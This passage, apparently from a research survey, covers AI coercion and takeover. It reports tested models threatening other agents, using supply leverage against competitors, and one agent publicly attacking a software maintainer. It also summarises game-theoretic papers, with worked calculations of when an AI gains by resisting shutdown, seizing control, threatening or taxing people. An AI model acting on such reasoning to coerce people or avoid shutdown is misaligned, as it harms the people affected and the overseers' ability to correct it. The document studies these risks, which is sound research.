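Some of the messages may not have been threats. In a comment on the study, Ozerov pointed out that decommissioning Atlas for failing to do the work was part of the scenario. A model that told Atlas this might have been trying to help Atlas. If someone else would decommission Atlas whatever the model did, the message is closer to what Schelling called a warning. Ozerov suggested giving the model a tool to delete Atlas, to see whether the model would carry out its threats.

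In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were explicitly instructed to influence other agents. They found that coercion sometimes worked, but its effects were smaller and less consistent than those of deception.

### Pressure on rivals and strangers

Claude models that refrain from blackmail may still use other kinds of pressure. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, made several models compete at selling from vending machines. It told them in the prompt that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year. According to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor depend on it for supplies.

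Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used this kind of leverage to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did not, although it sometimes fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the later Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models.

Anthropic reports that its models released after Haiku 4.5, which include Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, never committed blackmail in its test. Their training seems to have discouraged blackmail, an obvious crime, more than the business tactic of threatening to cut off a dependent customer. That tactic is also harder to classify, because refusing to sell to a stranger is ordinary business, but threatening to stop selling to someone who has come to depend on the seller could be coercion, depending on the baseline.

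Outside tests, at least one AI agent has also put pressure on a person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes an autonomous agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. This was badly designed coercion because the agent had already done the harm. The maintainer had a reason to give in only if he expected further attacks or thought the agent would retract the first one.

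## Whether a powerful AI would gain by attacking or coercing people

The agents in these tests could threaten a person, but none could have overpowered the people running the tests. Three recent papers use small formal models to work out what a much stronger AI would do. In the first, people and AI attack each other. In the second, an AI takes control if doing so is easy enough. In the third, a superintelligent AI may do better by taxing people than by destroying them. The papers' conclusions differ mostly because their assumptions differ.

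### A Prisoner's Dilemma between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI that has goals partly in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and is moderately powerful. "Moderately powerful" here means roughly as capable as people, within a wide margin. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one might face no threat from them.

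Under current law, an AI system is the property of its developer, which may retrain or delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the developer will want to do so even if the AI is only partly misaligned, meaning that some of its goals differ from the developer's. An AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% takes up computers that could run a replacement with an overlap of 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if the developer deletes it or changes them. If it resists, the government will side with the developer. The developer therefore gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

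The model has two players, people and AI, and each can attack or ignore the other. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

| Default game | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1000 each, although they would have got 3000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein expect an attack to be all-out, because a limited one invites a counterattack. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people.

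Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result depends on the payoffs. If conquest destroyed so much that a lone attacker got 2500 instead of 5000, the game would be a Stag Hunt, and each side would do better to hold back if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a mutual attack left each side with −1000 instead of 1000, the game would be Chicken, and a side that expected an attack would do better not to fight back. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. Their model shows how ordinary self-interest could lead to conflict, but it is weak evidence that the real payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

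### Legal rights as a remedy

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with legal punishment would fail to deter them from attacking, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. Schelling made the same point about human victims, who have no reason to comply with a threat if they will die either way.

#### A right not to be deleted

People could instead promise not to delete AI systems or change their goals, while still making them work for human purposes. In this version, people choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

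| With a right not to be deleted | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

There is now a peaceful equilibrium in which people exploit the AI and the AI obeys, because it gets 1500 by obeying and would get only 1000 by attacking. But people are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5000 by attacking instead of 3000 by obeying.

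The equilibrium is also fragile. Peace requires that the AI get more than 1000 from obeying and that people get more than 3000 from exploiting it, so the two payoffs must add up to more than 4000. In the default game, a lone attacker gets 5000 and the victim gets nothing, so there is enough to share. If a lone attacker got 3999, the default game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no version of this right could produce a peaceful equilibrium.

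The AI also has to believe that people will keep the promise. People could otherwise take everything the right gives the AI, so they will be tempted to withdraw the right. If the AI expects them to do so, it faces the same incentives as in the default game.

#### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. These rights let both sides gain from trade, unlike a right not to be deleted. If a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6, a sale at 3 benefits both. The right to sue lets each trust the other to keep the bargain.

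A contract between people and an AI not to attack each other wouldn't work, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, and perhaps nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, people might give an AI some computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer drug. Together, many such bargains could eventually be worth more than either side could seize today.

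Suppose we add trade to the default game, worth 300 a year to each side, and each side values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. All future trade is then worth 3000 today, so each side's payoff from peace rises to 6000. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5000 but ends the trade, so neither side gains by attacking if it expects the other to stay peaceful.

In this simplified calculation, trade makes peace easier to keep, but some mutual trust is still necessary. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could make cooperation the best choice whatever the other side does, but here a side that expects an attack still gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Trade has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each side gains by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the trade were worth 12,000, that threshold would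 fall to about 9%.

Rights would also make punishment useful. An AI that owns property and expects to keep it has something to lose, so people could deter it from fraud or violence with fines, as they do with companies.

#### Whether people would have anything to sell

The remedy works only if an AI wants something that people can provide. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that it would. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing either to make ten machine parts or to do engineering work worth $1,000. Each part it makes costs it $100 in lost engineering work. It would do better to buy parts for less than $100 each, even from a person who makes only one an hour.

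But this assumes that the person keeps the land, energy and materials they use. If the AI's own machines could make two parts an hour with those resources, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade rather than do the work itself, but not necessarily a reason to let people keep resources it could use better.

Another objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because the AI would also have more trade to lose. That answer is weaker for an AI that will soon be able to do without people. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights alone would not prevent every conflict.

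### When a takeover is worth its cost

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks how small an AI's losses from a takeover must be for it to gain overall. In the model, an AI earns a reward r in every period it keeps running. If it leaves people in control, they shut it down with probability p in each period, and it earns nothing after a shutdown. If it takes control immediately, it loses C and earns nothing in the first period, but then runs forever.

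The AI values a reward in the next period at a fraction γ of the same reward now. This fraction is called the discount factor, and a patient AI has one close to 1. A complying AI earns r now. It has a 1 − p chance of surviving to earn another r, which is worth γr today, and so on. Adding up all the periods gives

value of complying = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of taking over = γr / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, complying is worth 50.25r and taking over is worth 99r − C, where r is the reward per period and C is the loss the AI incurs by taking over. The AI therefore gains by taking over if C is less than 48.75r, or about 49 periods of reward.

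The result depends heavily on the AI's patience. If the discount factor were 0.9, complying would be worth about 9.2r, while even a takeover with no losses would be worth only 9r. With a 1% risk of shutdown, such a takeover is worthwhile only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.91.

#### If the takeover might fail

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. His paper doesn't calculate what happens if it can fail, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose a failed AI earns nothing more, and making the attempt doesn't itself reduce the AI's payoff. An attempt that succeeds with probability s is then worth 99r × s, which exceeds 50.25r only if s is above about 51%. If the attempt reduced the AI's payoff by 20r whether or not it succeeded, s would have to exceed about 71%.

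The required chance depends on how likely people are to shut the AI down if it complies. With the same discount factor of 0.99:

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of complying | Highest cost at which a certain takeover pays | Lowest chance of success at which a free attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | 8r | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25r | 48.75r | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2r | 89.8r | 9% |
| 100% | r | 98r | 1% |

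An AI that expects to be deleted immediately has much less to lose by attacking than one that expects to run for a long time. The same reasoning could lead an agent to blackmail an executive on the day it is due to be shut down. People therefore face a dilemma, because the more willing they are to shut down an AI, the more it gains by stopping them.

#### What the threshold depends on

These calculations apply to an AI that cares only about its own reward. Saklakov represents an aligned AI, one that shares people's values, by making the penalty for a takeover so large that no future reward could outweigh it. The formulas then yield compliance, but only because this assumption guarantees that result.

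Saklakov also gives a reason to expect misaligned AI systems to resist shutdown. He builds on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in many simple decision problems, the best plan for most possible goals avoids shutdown. An AI could have a reason to stay on even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because it can achieve very little once it is off. But the theorem covers most mathematically possible goals, and developers don't choose goals at random, so the goals of real systems may be exceptions. The theorem also describes agents that plan perfectly, whereas the models in the blackmail test varied widely in how they responded to the same shutdown.

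Saklakov concludes that when people can respond, no stable peace is possible unless the AI would lose by attacking. Otherwise, people who know that it would gain will try to shut it down first, and the AI will expect this. This conclusion leaves out a possible deal in which people guarantee never to shut the AI down. If the AI could believe them, complying would be worth 100r to it, more than the 99r from a free takeover. The AI in this model attacks only to avoid being shut down, so the guarantee would remove its motive. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's game also wants people's resources, so the same guarantee would not be enough.

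### Why a superintelligence might tax people

An AI that had taken over would still have to choose what to do with people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, studies an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his main example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc that people own.

If people can punish theft, and punishing costs them less than letting the theft pass, the AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it. Thompson then considers cases where people have less and less protection. In the first, the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI will take a smaller share to keep them producing in its own.

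Next, Thompson removes the rivals. The AI can steal everything now, but people then have little reason or means to keep producing. Or it can tax them, taking less each year and leaving enough for production to continue. Let S be what it gets in a year of stealing everything, T what it gets from a year's tax, and s what it gets in each year after stealing everything. The AI does better to tax if its discount factor is at least

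(S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose stealing everything yields 100 units of zinc in the first year and 10 in every later year, while a tax yields 40 every year. Taxing is worth more if the AI values next year's zinc at more than two-thirds (60/90) of this year's. An AI that values it at 90% will tax people, because taxes are then worth 400 in total and theft only 190.

Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat. The AI might commit to a fixed tax rate or a fair process for taking property, so that people feel safe enough to produce more. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

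In the worst case, an all-powerful AI has only one chance to steal. People can then produce just enough for themselves, leaving almost nothing to take. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Thompson took this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. For example, if buying the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 6, the AI must value later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery.

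Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is impatient.

#### When taxing fails

The fourth condition, which Thompson builds into the payoffs, is that an AI that has stolen everything gets less in later years than it would from taxes. In the example, it gets 10 a year instead of 40. But if the AI could replace people with machines that produced 50 a year from the same land and energy, it would get 100 the first year and 50 in each later year. Stealing would then be better than taxing, however patient the AI was.

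An AI that has no use for people's work or resources would have little reason to rob them, as Thompson notes, but it might still harm them as a side effect of its projects. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, but this would be hard if they have nothing it wants.

A long possible lifespan doesn't guarantee patience either. An AI may expect a rival to take its territory or a newer system to replace it. If it values next year's income at 99% of this year's but has a 40% chance of losing control each year, its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so it steals everything now.

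In Saklakov's model, patience makes an AI more willing to take over, because a takeover protects its future rewards. In Thompson's model, patience makes an AI that already has control less willing to steal, because theft reduces its future income. The two results are compatible, since a patient AI might seize power and then tax people instead of stealing from them.

### Where threats come in

The three papers differ on several points that matter to the result:

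| | Salib and Goldstein | Saklakov | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's chance of winning | Uncertain, since each side can badly damage the other | Certain | People can punish the AI in the first case but not in the others |
| People's value to the AI | None in the default game, but they become trading partners if it has rights | None | They produce something it wants |
| What the AI wants | Goals that partly conflict with people's | To keep earning its reward | As many resources as possible |
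| Number of AIs | One player | One | One or several |
| What the AI can do | Attack or ignore people, or obey them in one version | Take over or comply | Trade, take some or all of what people have, or ignore them |

None of the three lets the AI make a demand and carry out a threat only if people refuse. A game with two options, such as attacking and ignoring, can show whether conflict is better for the AI than peace, but not whether a threat would be better than both.

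We can add a threat to Saklakov's model. Suppose the AI demands that people give up the ability to shut it down. If they agree, it safely keeps earning its reward, which is worth 100r. If they refuse, assume they shut it down at once and it gets nothing. If complying carries a 1% chance of shutdown per period, the AI does better by making the threat when people are more than about 50% likely to give in.

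Whether it is also better than attacking depends on the cost of a takeover:

| Cost of a certain takeover | Value of taking over | Chance of people giving in that makes a threat better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99r | Above 99% |
| 30r | 69r | Above 69% |
| 48.75r | 50.25r | Above about 50% |

An AI that can seize control easily has little use for a threat that gives people time to react. A less powerful AI has more reason to bargain, because it would lose more by fighting. For a threat to work, it must convince people that it would carry out the threat if they refused and leave them alone if they gave in.

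Killing people and coercing them also achieve different things. Killing can remove a rival or free up land without the victims' cooperation. Coercion, as Schelling pointed out, requires victims who can comply, so it is useful to an AI only if people can provide what it wants, such as computing power, labour or access to a laboratory. An AI therefore has a reason to threaten people instead of killing them if it still depends on their work, but not if it only wants them out of its way.

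In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI strong enough to rob everyone could also threaten people who refused to work. This is a problem for his argument that people can protect themselves by not producing anything to steal. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, force lets employers get more work for less pay. Thompson does consider slavery, and says a patient owner would feed and educate slaves if doing so raised their output, which is a reason to expect people to survive but not to be treated well.

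Several AIs could be better or worse for people than one. In Thompson's second case, competition gives people alternatives. But the AIs could agree not to compete, or each could rush to take what it can before a rival does. Saklakov leaves conflicts with more than one AI for future work. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They think the first AI to match people's general abilities might act as one, even if it runs as millions of copies, because the copies could share the same goals.

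### Misjudged strength and shifting power

A powerful AI and the people it might fight could both gain from a settlement, because fighting destroys some of what they could have divided. Fearon made the same argument about states. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that two of the usual obstacles to a settlement are especially serious between AI and humans.

Poor information about strength can lead to conflict. People struggle to measure an AI's abilities or understand its internal workings, and an AI may interpret the same evidence differently. If people underestimate an AI, they may insist on terms that give it good reason to fight, or attempt a shutdown that it can resist. An AI can also overestimate itself. In the extended version of Saklakov's model, an AI with a 30% chance of success should comply when the risk of shutdown is 1% per period. If it thinks its chance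 is 60%, it will attack and probably lose.

This error would harm both sides. The attempt would be worth only 29.7r to the AI on average, compared with 50.25r from complying, and people might suffer great damage in defeating it. So even if attacking would be a mistake for the AI, people aren't necessarily safe from an attack.

The other obstacle is that an AI's strength may change quickly. States usually gain power over years by building industries and armies, but an AI could become much stronger after a single round of training. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a fight rises from 20% to 60% in a year, and fighting would set each side back by 10% of what is at stake, whoever wins. The share the AI could expect by fighting rises from 10% to 50%. That 40-point rise is larger than the 20% the two sides together save by keeping the peace, so by Powell's condition people may do better to attack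 early than to wait.

Salib and Goldstein raise the same problem as an objection to the right not to be deleted. If people expect an AI to become more dangerous, they have a reason to delete it while they still can, despite having promised not to. The AI then has a reason to hide its progress or act first. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem by making peace more valuable for both sides. But striking first is still better for people than waiting unless the gains from trade are large enough and people expect to keep their share once the AI is stronger.

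Goldstein proposes remedies for these obstacles. Better measurements of AI abilities would reduce the risk of misjudgement, and limits on how fast those abilities improve would reduce the shift in power. He also suggests designing AI systems to be more like people and giving them a part in democratic institutions.

### How strong current systems are

All three formal models describe AI systems that could seriously hurt or overpower people. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, assessed how close Anthropic's models were to posing such a danger in July 2026. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards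 or alignment training.

In the models, the AI's chance of success was too low for an attack to be worthwhile. We can infer little from this about what the same AI would do if its chances improved. An AI that complies because it would lose if it attacked behaves just like one that doesn't want to harm anyone, until it becomes strong enough to win.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives more weight to the models' motives. It rates undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally as "very unlikely", partly because of Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with deliberately misaligned ones. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the models.

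Limited capability may not protect people for long. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as it trains larger models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. AI systems that speed up AI research could also speed up the shift in power that makes a settlement difficult.

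Nobody can yet supply the numbers these models require. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more powerful AI systems would try to take control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made their models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.
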